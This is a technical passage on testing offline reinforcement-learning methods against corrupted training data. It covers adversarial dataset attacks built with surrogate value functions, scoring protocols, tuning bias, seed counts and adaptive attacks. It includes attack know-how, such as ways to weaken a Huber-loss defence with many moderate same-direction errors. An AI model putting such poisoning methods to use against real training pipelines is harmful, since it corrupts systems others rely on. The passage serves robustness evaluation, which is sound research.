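In a one-dimensional example, the other torques are held fixed and the surrogate's value depends on the example torque as $Q_p = 50 - 10(\hat a - 0.5)^2$. This value is highest at a torque of 0.5. It is 49.1 at the recorded torque of 0.2, and its lowest value in the box is 41.9, at −0.4. Starting from $z = 0$, the slope with respect to $z$ is 3.6, so the first update sets $z$ to −0.036 and the torque to about 0.178. The slope steepens as the torque moves away from 0.5. The torque reaches −0.4 after 16 updates, and clipping keeps it there for the other 84.

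That calculation uses the raw gradient, but many attacks of this kind use only its sign, so every entry of $z$ moves by exactly 0.01 per update whatever the slope. The example would then take all 100 updates to reach −0.4. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient, would behave more like the sign version.

The difference between raw-gradient and sign updates matters when the value function is flatter. Dividing all the rewards by ten doesn't change which policies are good, but it flattens the curve in the example to $5 - (\hat a - 0.5)^2$. A hundred raw-gradient updates then bring the torque only to about −0.11, roughly halfway to the edge of the box, while sign updates still reach −0.4. With raw gradients, the strength of the attack therefore depends on the units of the reward as well as on $\varepsilon$.

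The published procedure gives the step size but doesn't specify whether each step uses the raw gradient, its sign or an optimiser. It requires only that the starting point lie inside the box. The instructions that Yang, Zhong and colleagues released with their code list the attack options and the defaults (a scale of 1.0 and a rate of 30%), but they don't specify the step rule either. Anyone repeating the attack has to take the rule from the attack routine in the code, and should report how many of the altered entries finish at the edge of the box, as a direct measure of how much of the budget the attack used.

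A single descent can also stop at a local minimum. If the surrogate's value has two local minima inside the box, the starting point determines which one the attack finds. Repeating the descent from several starting points and keeping the lowest result would reduce this problem, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of starting points.

### Torques beyond the legal range

The box limits how far the noise can move an action, but the result can still exceed 1, the largest torque that Walker2d accepts. If the recorded torque is 0.2, every value in the box is legal. If it is 0.7, the box runs from 0.1 to 1.3, and a quarter of the random draws exceed the limit. If it is 1, half of the draws do.

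Yang and colleagues describe clipping $z$ to the box but don't mention clipping the resulting action to the legal range. Without that second clipping, a simple range check would expose part of the corruption, since an uncorrupted log of commands between −1 and 1 cannot contain a torque of 1.3. In the adversarial version, the surrogate was also never trained on such actions, so its value for them is an extrapolation. The attack may therefore exploit an error in the network instead of finding a bad action.

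Clipping keeps the altered torques within range but weakens the corruption. For a torque recorded at exactly 1, clipping would undo every upward change, and so half of the random changes in that dimension. Clipping and not clipping are both defensible, but a report of the test should state which it uses and what share of the altered torques fell outside the range before any clipping.

No equally simple check exists for next states. The noise shifts each joint's angle and speed independently, so it may produce a posture that the robot could never reach from the recorded state in one step. The standard deviation is computed over the whole log, whereas one step changes most of these values only a little. A shift of half a standard deviation can therefore be many times larger than the real movement, so it is hard to regard an attack with $\varepsilon = 1$ on actions as equal in severity to one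 with $\varepsilon = 1$ on next states, though both use the same unit.

### The ten-step attack

The attack in Ye and colleagues came from an overlapping group of researchers in the same year, and the two are easy to confuse. It accompanies UWMSG, a version of MSG that gives uncertain transitions less weight, and it corrupts only rewards and next states. For next states it differs from the later recipe in almost every setting:

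| | 100-step attack | 10-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | EDAC | MSG for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, EDAC for Hopper |
| Step size | 0.01 | $\varepsilon/10$ |
| Printed objective | $Q_p(\hat s', \pi_p(\hat s'))$ | $Q_p(s', \pi_p(\hat s'))$ |
| HalfCheetah, rate and scale | 30%, 1.0 | 30%, 1.2 |
| Walker2d, rate and scale | 30%, 1.0 | 10%, 0.3 |
| Hopper, rate and scale | 30%, 1.0 | 10%, 0.5 |

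Ye and colleagues use EDAC as the surrogate for Hopper because it did much better than MSG on that task with clean data. This is sensible, since a surrogate that performs poorly is likely to misidentify which states are bad. *Uncertainty Weighted MSG for Offline RL with Data Corruption*, YangRui2015's repository accompanying the paper, lists the same pairing of surrogates and tasks.

The printed objectives of the two attacks differ. The 100-step attack searches for a next state with a low value. The formula for the 10-step attack keeps the true next state in $Q_p$ and changes only the policy's input, so it searches for a false state that would make the policy choose a bad action in the true one. This suits an attack on a running policy's observations better than an attack on a dataset, because the learner never acts in the true next state during training. It computes $r + \gamma V(\hat s')$,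 which uses the value of the false state instead of the true one. The formula may be a misprint. If the code follows it, the attack doesn't aim at the Q-target.

The budgets also differ widely on some tasks. Ye and colleagues summarise each attack as the number of altered transitions multiplied by $\varepsilon$, which approximates the cumulative corruption $\zeta$. Their Walker2d attack on next states comes to 9,050, while a 30% rate at scale 1 on the same dataset comes to about 90,600, ten times as much. On HalfCheetah they use the "medium" dataset of a million transitions instead of medium-replay, so the two sets of scores come from different data. They chose the attack strengths task by task because tasks differ in how much corruption they tolerate, so comparisons are informative within a task but not between tasks.

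Their experiments are also narrower than their theory. The theory allows for an adversary who acts during data collection, so one corrupted step can change everything the data collector does next. The experiments alter transitions only after the dataset is complete, leaving the steps around each one unchanged.

### Equal scale, unequal size

Papers usually compare random and adversarial corruption at the same $\varepsilon$ and attribute the difference in scores to the attacker's choice of direction. But $\varepsilon$ is only the largest permitted change. Uniform noise rarely uses all of it. Its root-mean-square size in each dimension is

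$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}\lambda^2\,d\lambda} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.58\,\varepsilon.$$

An attack that pushes a dimension to the edge of the box changes it by $\varepsilon$. This is about 1.7 times the root-mean-square change from uniform noise at the same nominal scale, and three times the mean squared change. For Walker2d's six torques, the root-mean-square length of the whole change, measured in standard deviations, is 1.41 for uniform noise and 2.45 for a change to a corner of the box. For its 17 state dimensions, the lengths are 2.38 and 4.12.

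Whether an attack reaches the edge of the box depends on details the published procedure does not specify. If each update has a fixed length, a hundred updates of 0.01 can move an entry of $z$ by at most 1. The next table shows the resulting attack sizes per dimension, in standard deviations, assuming $Q_p$ keeps falling in one direction across the box.

| Change | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
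|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Fixed-length updates from $z = 0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed-length updates from a uniformly random start | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| Attack that reaches the edge | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At scale 2, fixed-length updates from zero would produce an adversarial change smaller than the random noise it is supposed to outdo. Yang and colleagues run tests at scale 2 on Walker2d and Hopper, so the step rule affects how to interpret those results. The 10-step attack avoids the problem because its step grows with $\varepsilon$, so ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ cover the distance from the centre to the edge at any scale.

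With raw gradients, a dimension that hardly affects $Q_p$ stays near its starting value, which could be zero or anywhere in the box. The safest course is to measure the size of the finished corruption and report it alongside $\varepsilon$.

This reference suggests a control that separates size from direction: random-sign noise of full size. For each dimension $j$ of a chosen transition, toss a fair coin and set

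$$\hat a_j = a_j + b_j\, \varepsilon\, \sigma_{a,j}, \qquad b_j = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

The example torque then becomes either −0.4 or 0.8. Every change is as large as the box allows, but its sign is random rather than chosen to do harm. If the real attack makes smaller changes than the box allows, the control can copy the attack's $|z_j|$ for each transition and randomise only the signs. The control should alter the same transitions as the attack and handle illegal torques in the same way.

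The gap between the scores under uniform noise and random-sign noise then mainly measures the effect of size, and the gap between random-sign noise and the attack measures the effect of direction. Direction should matter when there are many dimensions. Random signs match the attacker's corner on average once in 64 tries with six torques, and once in 131,072 with 17 state dimensions. If $Q_p$ is roughly linear within the box and equally sensitive to all $d$ dimensions, random signs leave it unchanged on average, with a typical change of $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the change the attack causes. That is 41% for six dimensions and 24% for 17. Whether the learner's final score follows the same pattern has to be tested.

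A rougher comparison, which requires no new attack, is between uniform noise at a scale of 1.73 and a full-size attack at scale 1. The two have the same root-mean-square size, although some of the noise's individual changes are larger.

### Mixed corruption

A mixed attack on a stored dataset combines rules for all four elements. Those of Yang and colleagues are:

| Element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
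|---|---|---|
| State | $s + \lambda \odot \sigma_s$ | The state in the box with the lowest $Q_p(\hat s, a)$ |
| Action | $a + \lambda \odot \sigma_a$ | The action in the box with the lowest $Q_p(s, \hat a)$ |
| Reward | A new value, uniform from $-30\varepsilon$ to $30\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon r$ |
| Next state | $s' + \lambda \odot \sigma_{s'}$ | The next state in the box with the lowest $Q_p(\hat s', \pi_p(\hat s'))$ |

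Unlike noise in the other elements, reward noise does not depend on standard deviations, and the random rule discards the true value entirely. Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because offline learners tended to tolerate small random changes in reward. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the adversarial rule reverses the reward's sign, a change of $2|r|$, while the random rule produces a root-mean-square change of $\sqrt{r^2 + 300}$, which is larger unless the reward exceeds 10 in size. A HalfCheetah agent that earns 7,300 over 1,000 steps, about what the better agents of Ye and colleagues managed under random reward noise, averages 7.3 per step. Random noise is therefore often the larger disturbance for rewards, which also affects mixed scores.

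Because the random mixed attack draws its transitions afresh for each element, a transition escapes all four draws with probability $(1-c)^4$. The full distribution is:

| Rate per element | No element altered | One | Two | Three or four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 29% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 41% | 41% | 15% | 3% |
| 30% | 24% | 41% | 26% | 8% |

Yang and colleagues ran their mixed tests at corruption rates of 10% and 20%, with scales of 1 and 2. The TRACER tests use a rate of 30% and a scale of 1, under the name "simultaneous" corruption. This could mean a single draw for all four elements, which would leave 70% of transitions clean. But the draws were probably independent, which would leave 24% clean, because the tests follow the settings of Yang and colleagues. The difference between 24% and 70% is larger than most differences in rate that robustness papers examine.

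The amount of clean data left also depends on which elements of a transition the learner uses. At a 30% corruption rate, the state and action used by behaviour cloning are both intact in 49% of transitions. The same 49% are clean for IQL's $V$ loss, but its $Q$ loss uses all four elements, and only 24% of transitions have all four intact. A mixed attack therefore affects methods that learn values more, even without counting the errors that spread from one target to another.

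The storage format makes little difference to this last figure. Corrupting 30% of a trajectory's states, 30% of its actions and 30% of its rewards in separate random draws leaves 34% of its steps intact. But each transition cut from the trajectory for IQL also needs an uncorrupted next state, which brings the share of intact transitions back to 24%.

A test of whether corrupting several elements is worse than corrupting one can hold constant either the corruption rate per element or the share of clean transitions. Keeping the rate per element at 30% introduces more kinds of error and also leaves far fewer transitions clean. To keep 70% of transitions clean, the rate per element must fall to $1 - 0.7^{1/4}$, or about 8.5%, when four elements are corrupted, and to about 16% when only actions and next states are. Running both versions would show how much of the damage comes from combining errors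 and how much from losing clean data.

At a 30% rate, an adversarial mixed attack corrupts both the state and the action in 9% of transitions. In these, the attacker can choose the false action by minimising $Q_p(s, \hat a)$ at the true state or $Q_p(\hat s, \hat a)$ at the false one. The second option fits the learner's data better, because the learner will see the false state, but it makes the result depend on the order of the attacks. Optimising both changes together could find a lower value than either sequence. For random noise, the order doesn't matter as long as the standard deviations come from the clean data.

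Whatever the mixture, it helps to save the corrupted dataset alongside the clean one. Yang and colleagues save the result of each gradient-based attack and load it for later training, so they don't have to repeat the attack and different learners can train on identical data. If every random seed loads the same file, however, the spread between seeds doesn't reflect the variation in which transitions are corrupted. Using a few independently corrupted files would include that variation. The examples in the released instructions spell the option for corrupting states as `--corrupt_obs` for random noise but `--corruption_obs` for the adversarial attack. Counting the entries that differ from the clean data shows whether an option took effect.

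## Training on corrupted data and scoring the policy

The usual protocol for turning a corrupted dataset into a robustness score comes from Yang and colleagues:

1. Take the medium-replay dataset, version 2, for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.
2. Corrupt one element at a rate of $c = 0.3$ and a scale of $\varepsilon = 1$. Three tasks and four elements give 12 settings for random corruption and 12 for adversarial corruption.
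3. Train the learner for 3 million steps on batches of 256 transitions.
4. Run the trained policy in the unaltered simulator for ten episodes of at most 1,000 steps each, and average the returns.
5. Repeat the training and the evaluation with four random seeds.
6. Convert the returns to normalised scores and average them.

The training is long for datasets of this size. Three million batches contain 768 million transitions, and the Walker2d file holds about 302,000, so the learner samples each transition, clean or corrupted, about 2,500 times and has ample opportunity to memorise individual errors. The tester should decide in advance which point in training to score, because the learning curves of Yang and colleagues show some baselines losing much of their performance during training. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards requires trials in the clean environment, which an offline learner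 can't run.

He and colleagues also test in the clean simulator, although their agents keep learning online. They point out that offline evaluation is usually deterministic, with the policy always taking its most probable action. If corruption only makes the policy more erratic, the score may hardly change. The choice of policy type matters in training too. The official IQL code uses a random (Gaussian) policy, but Yang and colleagues found that this policy generally did worse than a deterministic one on corrupted data, so their "IQL" scores come from the deterministic version.

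The standard corruption rate and scale don't suit every task. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot receives a reward only for reaching its goal, Yang and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.2 and the scale for states and next states to 0.3. Behaviour cloning still got the lowest possible score, 0.0, in all 16 settings, so its results can't show which corruption is worse.

### Medium-replay or medium-expert data

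Medium-replay data contain the agent's early failures as well as its later, moderate successes. To do well, a learner has to work out which recorded actions were better, which requires value estimates that false rewards and next states can distort. In medium-expert data, half of the transitions come from an expert, so a learner can do fairly well by copying the recorded actions.

The average scores under random corruption show the difference. Robust IQL is the defence that Yang and colleagues propose.

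| Dataset | BC | EDAC | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 23.7 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| Medium-expert | 69.3 | 19.4 | 81.5 | 95.3 |

Robust IQL scored 2.5 times as much as BC on medium-replay data but only 1.4 times on medium-expert data. On Walker2d with false states, BC had the best medium-expert score of the seven methods tested, at 106.2. Testing only on medium-expert data can also hide a failure. With random false next states, IQL scored 69.7 on Hopper's medium-expert data but 1.3 on its medium-replay data.

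A good result on medium-expert data is therefore evidence that a learner can preserve good behaviour despite the corruption. It is weaker evidence that the learner can still improve on mediocre behaviour, which is the usual reason for choosing reinforcement learning over copying the behaviour in the data.

### From returns to a percentage

The normalised score is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

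where $R$ is the average return of the policy under test. Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that a random policy on Walker2d earns 100 and an expert 5,100. A cloned policy that earns 900 after training on clean data then scores $100 \times 800/5{,}000 = 16.0$. If it earns 580 after training on data with false states, it scores 9.6.

The degradation percentage compares the two scores:

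$$\text{degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score}} = 100 \times \frac{16.0 - 9.6}{16.0} = 40\%.$$

The same calculation on the raw returns would give $320/900$, or 36%. The percentages differ because the normalised scale sets the random policy's return to zero. Anyone reporting a percentage loss therefore needs to state which scale it uses.

Yang and colleagues report an average degradation for each method but don't print the formula. Their BC results make it possible to reconstruct it. BC ignores rewards and next states, so its scores with those elements corrupted serve as its clean scores: 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper. Random corruption of the other two elements then gives these losses, with a minus sign for a gain:

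| Task | Clean score | False states | Loss | False actions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 33.4 | 6.7% | 36.2 | −1.1% |
| Walker2d | 16.0 | 9.6 | 40.0% | 18.1 | −13.1% |
| Hopper | 19.5 | 21.5 | −10.3% | 22.8 | −16.9% |

The remaining six losses are zero, so the mean of all 12 is 0.4%, which matches the published figure. The same method gives the published 13.4% for adversarial corruption. The average degradation is therefore the mean of the losses in the separate settings. Calculating the loss in the average score instead would give 13.6% in the adversarial case.

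### A small loss from a low score

The 0.4% figure includes a 40% loss on Walker2d, offset by apparent gains elsewhere that are probably due to chance. Half of the 12 settings can't affect BC, and leaving them out doubles its adversarial degradation from 13.4% to 26.9%.

Percentage degradation, even when calculated correctly, can make a weak method look good. Under random corruption, Robust IQL loses 17.0% of its score on average, over 40 times as much as BC. But its average score is 60.0 against BC's 23.7, so it would be the better choice for controlling a robot. A policy that does not depend on its training data and always scores 5 would have zero degradation.

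The percentage also gives equal losses different weights. BC's loss of 6.4 points on Walker2d counts as 40%, but the same loss would be 8% for a method with a clean score of 80. A designer can also reduce a method's degradation by making the method perform worse on clean data. Reporting the clean score, the corrupted score and the difference in points avoids all of these problems.

Another remedy is to divide by a fixed scale. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) test agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. They disturb the agents' camera images by varying amounts, plot return against the size of the disturbance, and divide the area under the curve by the area for a fixed maximum score. The same calculation works with corruption rates. Suppose the maximum score is 100 and a learner scores 80 on clean data, 60 at a corruption rate of 15% and 20 at 30%. The average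 height of its curve is 55, or 0.55 of the maximum. A learner that scores 20 at every rate gets 0.20, even though its score doesn't degrade at all and the first learner's falls by 75% at the highest rate.

Averaging over settings can hide severe failures in some of them. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared five agents under 432 attacks, and the agent with the best mean and median failed catastrophically under some attacks. The paper recommends using the minimum return or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases.

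For the 12 random-corruption settings of Yang and colleagues, CVaR at 25% is the average of a method's three lowest scores. Robust IQL gets 32.9, BC 13.9 and IQL 13.5. IQL's overall average is almost 20 points higher than BC's, but IQL does no better than BC on this measure. The comparison is only rough because methods usually score higher on some tasks than on others.

### Behaviour cloning as a test of the pipeline

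Behavior cloning (BC) must score the same with clean data, false rewards and false next states, so comparing the three scores is an easy way to check the code. With the same seeds, the same batch order and deterministic computation, the three runs should produce numerically identical policies.

A difference would point to a bug. For example, a program may store the next states as a view of the state array shifted by one step. Because the two share memory, adding noise to the next states would also corrupt the states and change BC's score. The check would also reveal noise added to the wrong element, or a corruption routine that uses up random numbers meant for training.

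Input normalisation can legitimately make BC's scores differ between clean data and data with false next states. Robust IQL rescales its inputs with a mean and variance computed over the states and next states together. If the tester gives BC the same preprocessing, false next states slightly alter its inputs.

In Yang and colleagues' tables, behavior cloning (BC) has the same mean score and spread under reward corruption as under dynamics corruption, for example 35.8±0.9 on HalfCheetah. Copying one set of runs into both rows would produce the same match, so it doesn't show that anyone tested the code by running BC separately on each corrupted dataset.

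Corruption that had no effect would also pass the check, so a second run should use a learner known to be sensitive to false next states. EDAC is one such learner. It scored 87.1 on clean Walker2d data in the tests of An and colleagues, and −0.1 after random corruption of the next states.

The Decision Transformer also has two identical rows, in its case for observations and dynamics, because these are the same attack in its trajectory format. Averaging over all 12 settings counts that attack twice. Counting it once lowers the Decision Transformer's average under random corruption from 46.0 to 44.2.

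### Settings chosen for a known attack

Robust IQL trains several Q-networks, takes a low quantile of their estimates, and uses a Huber loss to limit the influence of large errors. Yang and colleagues tried 3 or 5 networks, quantiles of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and four values of the Huber parameter $\delta$ between 0.1 and 3. They chose one of these 24 combinations for each task and type of corruption, and used nine different combinations across the 12 random-corruption settings.

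This assumes knowledge that a user would rarely have. On Hopper, the chosen $\delta$ is 1.0 when random values replace some of the rewards but 0.1 when an attacker reverses their sign. An engineer who suspects that a log is corrupted would need to know which element is false, and in what way, before training. Yang and colleagues kept plain IQL's two main parameters fixed in all experiments, so its results did not benefit from such knowledge.

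Searching can also inflate a score by luck. If all 24 combinations are equally good and the average over four seeds has a standard error of 2.5 points, the best of the 24 will appear about 4.9 points better than it is, on average. Running the chosen combination again with new seeds removes this bias, but Yang and colleagues don't report using separate seeds for the search.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* gives an idea of how much one parameter can matter. It reports these scores for its defence, TRACER, on Hopper at four values of the Huber threshold, here called $\kappa$:

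| Corruption | $\kappa = 0.01$ | $\kappa = 0.1$ | $\kappa = 0.5$ | $\kappa = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, next states | 52.6 | 57.5 | 45.1 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial, rewards | 82.2 | 61.3 | 56.7 | 51.3 |

These are averages of only two seeds, but the 31-point range for the false rewards is larger than many of the gaps between methods. The best value also differs between the two attacks. With tuning, TRACER beat Robust IQL in seven of the eight Hopper settings, up from five.

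A fairer test would use one combination of parameters throughout, chosen without regard to the attack. When Yang and colleagues varied the parameters under mixed corruption on Hopper and Walker2d, five networks, a quantile of 0.1 and $\delta = 1$ were each best or close to it. None of their 12 random-corruption settings uses that combination. Scores for it would show how well the defence works when the user doesn't know what is wrong with the data.

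### Four seeds

Under adversarial corruption of Hopper's next states, Robust IQL scored 65.7±21.1. Yang and colleagues don't define the ± figure. If it is the standard deviation over four seeds, the standard error is about 10.6 and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32 to 99. If it is the standard error, the interval is twice as wide.

Such a result still shows that Robust IQL beats plain IQL, which scored 1.3±1.1, at least under the narrower reading. It can't separate Robust IQL from TRACER, which scored 61.1±6.2 in the same setting. Averages over settings don't clearly separate them either. Under random corruption, Robust IQL averages 60.0 and TRACER 61.1, and the standard error of that difference is about 1 point even if every ± is a standard deviation.

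When the spread is wide, the mean may also be a score that no trained policy achieved. For example, three runs that score 78 and one that scores 29 have a mean of 65.8 and a spread of 21.2. In that case the method would be a good one that sometimes fails, which is different from one that reliably scores in the sixties. Reporting all four scores would take little space and show which kind of method it is.

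The TRACER paper's results on Hopper at different rates of mixed corruption also seem noisy. Robust IQL scores 43.9 at a rate of 10%, 55.9 at 20% and 22.5 at 30%. More corruption is unlikely to have helped, so the rise from 10% to 20% is probably due to random variation between seeds.

Running more test episodes doesn't make up for training with too few seeds. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes, a hundred times the usual ten, but trained each agent with only three seeds. With that many episodes, a tester can measure each trained policy precisely, but the small number of seeds limits what they can conclude about the learning algorithm.

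Long training times probably explain the small number of seeds. Robust IQL takes 9.2 seconds per thousand steps on Hopper, so a full training run takes 7.7 hours. If the other tasks take about as long, testing one method on all 24 settings with four seeds requires 96 runs, or about 740 hours. A tester with a fixed amount of compute might learn more from running ten seeds on the few settings that matter than from running four on all of them.

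### One baseline, two scores

In tests by Yang and colleagues, UWMSG, the uncertainty-weighted version of MSG, scored 82.0±17.6 on Hopper with randomly corrupted actions. The TRACER paper reports 53.4±5.4 for the same method, task, corruption rate and scale. On Walker2d, the scores are 61.2 and 31.5, respectively. These two settings account for three-quarters of the difference between the two papers' overall averages for UWMSG under random corruption, which are 34.0 and 27.5.

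IQL scored 76.3 on Hopper with false actions, so the discrepancy changes whether UWMSG beats it or clearly loses to it. Different parameter settings, code versions or corrupted files could each explain the gap, and it isn't clear from the published descriptions which one does.

For BC, EDAC, MSG, CQL, IQL and Robust IQL, the two papers report identical scores and spreads under single-element corruption, to the last decimal. Independent training runs are very unlikely to match exactly, so the later paper almost certainly reuses the earlier scores. This saves hundreds of hours of computation, but it means the agreement doesn't count as replication. UWMSG is apparently the only shared baseline that was measured independently in both papers, and its scores differ by almost 30 points in two settings.

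Even the attacks may differ between papers. For false next states, the formula in the TRACER paper evaluates the surrogate's policy at the true next state, while Yang and colleagues' formula uses the false one, though this may be only a misprint. Running old and new methods on the same saved corrupted files would ensure that they face the same attack.

### Attacks aimed at the defence

An attack computed with an EDAC surrogate is not tailored to the defence under test, and the results suggest that this weakens the attack. In five of the 12 settings, Robust IQL scored higher under adversarial corruption than under random corruption. On Walker2d with false states, it scored 70.0 under adversarial corruption and 28.4 under random corruption. On Hopper with false next states, the scores were 65.7 and 51.5.

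A first correction is to take the lower of the two scores in each setting, which requires no new experiments. This reduces Robust IQL's adversarial average from 56.2 to 50.7, and IQL's from 33.1 to 30.6. Two attacks are still a small sample of what an attacker could try.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence. For a corrupted dataset, the attacker's problem is

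$$\min_{\hat D \in B(D)} J\big(A(\hat D)\big),$$

where $D$ is the clean dataset, $B(D)$ the set of corrupted versions within the budget, $A$ the learning algorithm including its defence, and $J$ the return of the policy it learns. Solving this directly is impractical, since every candidate $\hat D$ needs a full training run, or 7.7 hours for Robust IQL. Three approximations are cheaper:

- **Replace the surrogate.** The attacker trains the defence itself on the clean data and uses its value function in place of EDAC's.
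- **Exploit the defence's weak point.** With a Huber loss, any error beyond $\delta$ pulls on the Q-network with the same force. At $\delta = 1$, a target that is wrong by 200 does no more harm in one update than a target that is wrong by 2. The attacker should therefore prefer many moderate errors in the same direction to a few extreme ones. The Q-networks may also agree on such errors, in which case a low quantile would give little protection.
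- **Try many attacks.** The attacker varies the surrogate, the objective and the step size, trains the defence on each corrupted file, and keeps the most harmful one.

In recent work, Andam and colleagues trained agents with six defences against falsified observations, then tested each trained policy against 432 configurations of one learned attack. The strongest 5% of configurations, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences, so an attack tuned against one defence was often weak against another. In the full evaluation, each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200.

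The Walker2d results from Andam and colleagues show that a single type of attack can reverse a ranking. PA-ATLA is a defence that trains against a learned attacker, and Advis is the method Andam and colleagues propose. The table gives the lowest return under each attack.

| Defence | Attack guided by a learned Q-function | Attack by a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 |

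Advis scores higher under the first attack and PA-ATLA under the second. Advis has the higher worst-case score across both, at 2,155 to PA-ATLA's 1,624. Testing this thoroughly took a lot of computation, with the final evaluation of six methods using about 8,300 CPU-hours per environment.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of a defence's apparent benefit disappears under an adaptive attack. They first compute the recovery, which is the share of the lost return that the defence restores:

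$$\text{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

For example, if an agent scores 90 without an attack, 30 under attack and 60 under attack with the defence, the recovery is 0.5. If an attacker adapts the attack to the defence and brings the defended score down to 36, the recovery falls to 0.1. The adaptive gap is the difference between the two recoveries, here 0.4. In their experiments, defences that filter the input image, such as compression and smoothing, recovered little under adaptive attacks.

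Both of these studies corrupt the observations of a trained policy, so their figures don't apply to corrupted training data, but their procedure does. The tester fixes the defence first, then searches for the attack that hurts it most, and reports both the result and the size of the search. Until a defence has been tested this way, its adversarial score is better read as its performance on one particular corrupted dataset.

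### What a report of results should state

- **Data:** the dataset's version and size, the elements altered, the rate and scale for each, and the share of transitions with any alteration. The TRACER paper states this share for its mixed attack.
- **Attack:** the surrogate, the measured size of the changes, and whether the attacker took the defence into account.
- **Training and evaluation:** the number of steps, the batch size, the checkpoint scored, the number of test episodes, and whether the policy acts deterministically.
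- **Scores:** the clean and corrupted scores in every setting, with BC as a baseline and the worst setting next to the average.
- **Tuning:** the combinations tried, the basis for the choice, the effort spent on the baselines, and the score with one fixed combination.
- **Uncertainty:** the score for each seed, the meaning of any ± figure, and the number of separately corrupted files.
- **Origin of the baselines:** which scores come from new runs and which from earlier papers.

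## What corrupted actions do to offline learning

Random errors in the recorded actions do only mild harm to most offline learners, but adversarial errors roughly halve most learners' scores. In Yang and colleagues' tests, seven of nine methods scored higher on average with random errors in the actions than with random errors in any other element of the data. These tests use the standard corruption rate of 30% and scale of 1. Each cell of the table gives the score on medium-replay data under random corruption, then under adversarial corruption.

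| Learner | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 36.2 / 14.0 | 18.1 / 5.4 | 22.8 / 15.5 | 25.7 / 11.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 36.3 / 16.6 | 10.3 / 9.5 | 15.5 / 14.0 | 20.7 / 13.4 |
| CQL | 19.9 / −2.3 | 62.7 / 27.0 | 69.8 / 32.2 | 50.8 / 19.0 |
| MSG | 52.0 / 37.3 | 25.3 / 5.4 | 37.6 / 23.0 | 38.3 / 21.9 |
| UWMSG | 53.8 / 39.4 | 61.2 / 7.4 | 82.0 / 34.0 | 65.7 / 26.9 |
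| EDAC | 47.4 / 32.7 | 83.2 / 41.9 | 100.8 / 25.7 | 77.1 / 33.4 |
| SQL | 42.9 / 32.7 | 76.0 / 31.3 | 73.4 / 30.0 | 64.1 / 31.3 |
| IQL | 42.2 / 27.5 | 71.3 / 27.5 | 76.3 / 37.9 | 63.3 / 31.0 |
| Robust IQL | 42.9 / 31.7 | 84.6 / 66.1 | 90.6 / 63.6 | 72.7 / 53.8 |

(SQL, like IQL, learns its policy by weighted imitation and uses no large ensemble.)

EDAC does best under random corruption, with an average score of 77.1. That is only 6 points below what An and colleagues obtained with clean data, and most of the loss is on HalfCheetah. When the corruption is adversarial instead of random, EDAC's average falls to 33.4, IQL's falls from 63.3 to 31.0, and Robust IQL's falls from 72.7 to 53.8. Robust IQL leads under adversarial corruption because of its scores on Walker2d and Hopper. On HalfCheetah, four other methods score higher, even though Yang and colleagues tuned Robust IQL for each setting.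 EDAC's adversarial average is uncertain because its Walker2d score has a spread of ±24.0.

### Twice the scale

An adversarial change at scale 1 can be up to 1.7 times the typical size of a random one, so part of the gap may come from size. Yang and colleagues also tested seven of the methods at scale 2, on Walker2d and Hopper:

| Learner | Walker2d, random | Walker2d, adversarial | Hopper, random | Hopper, adversarial |
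|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 13.3 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 9.9 |
| CQL | 15.4 | 1.7 | 19.2 | 14.7 |
| MSG | 16.3 | 4.8 | 35.9 | 22.8 |
| EDAC | 77.5 | 9.2 | 31.9 | 23.3 |
| SQL | 79.0 | 5.6 | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| IQL | 69.9 | 3.0 | 75.1 | 21.8 |
| Robust IQL | 82.9 | 7.9 | 92.7 | 23.8 |

A fairer comparison is between random noise at scale 2 and an attack at scale 1. The noise has a root-mean-square size of 1.15 standard deviations, which is more than the attack can reach. Yet IQL scores 69.9 and 75.1 with the noise, against 27.5 and 37.9 under the attack. Robust IQL scores 82.9 and 92.7, against 66.1 and 63.6. Only CQL does worse with the noise. The direction of the errors therefore matters more than their size, unless clipping to the legal torque range shrank the random noise a great deal.

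At scale 2, the attack also defeats the defence. Robust IQL scores 7.9 on Walker2d, about half the 16.0 that plain copying scores from the intact log, and on Hopper it is level with EDAC. Its published average of 46.6 over all eight adversarial settings at this scale obscures this failure.

The published description of the attack leaves open whether doubling the scale changes the attack. If the updates started from zero and had a fixed length, the attacks at scales 1 and 2 would be the same. But IQL's score on Walker2d drops from 27.5 to 3.0 when the scale doubles, with its main parameters unchanged, so the attack must have used at least some of the larger range that scale 2 allows.

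### How a harmful action comes to look good

The explanation below is inferred from the learners' loss functions. Yang and colleagues did not trace its steps inside a trained network, though several of their results are relevant to them.

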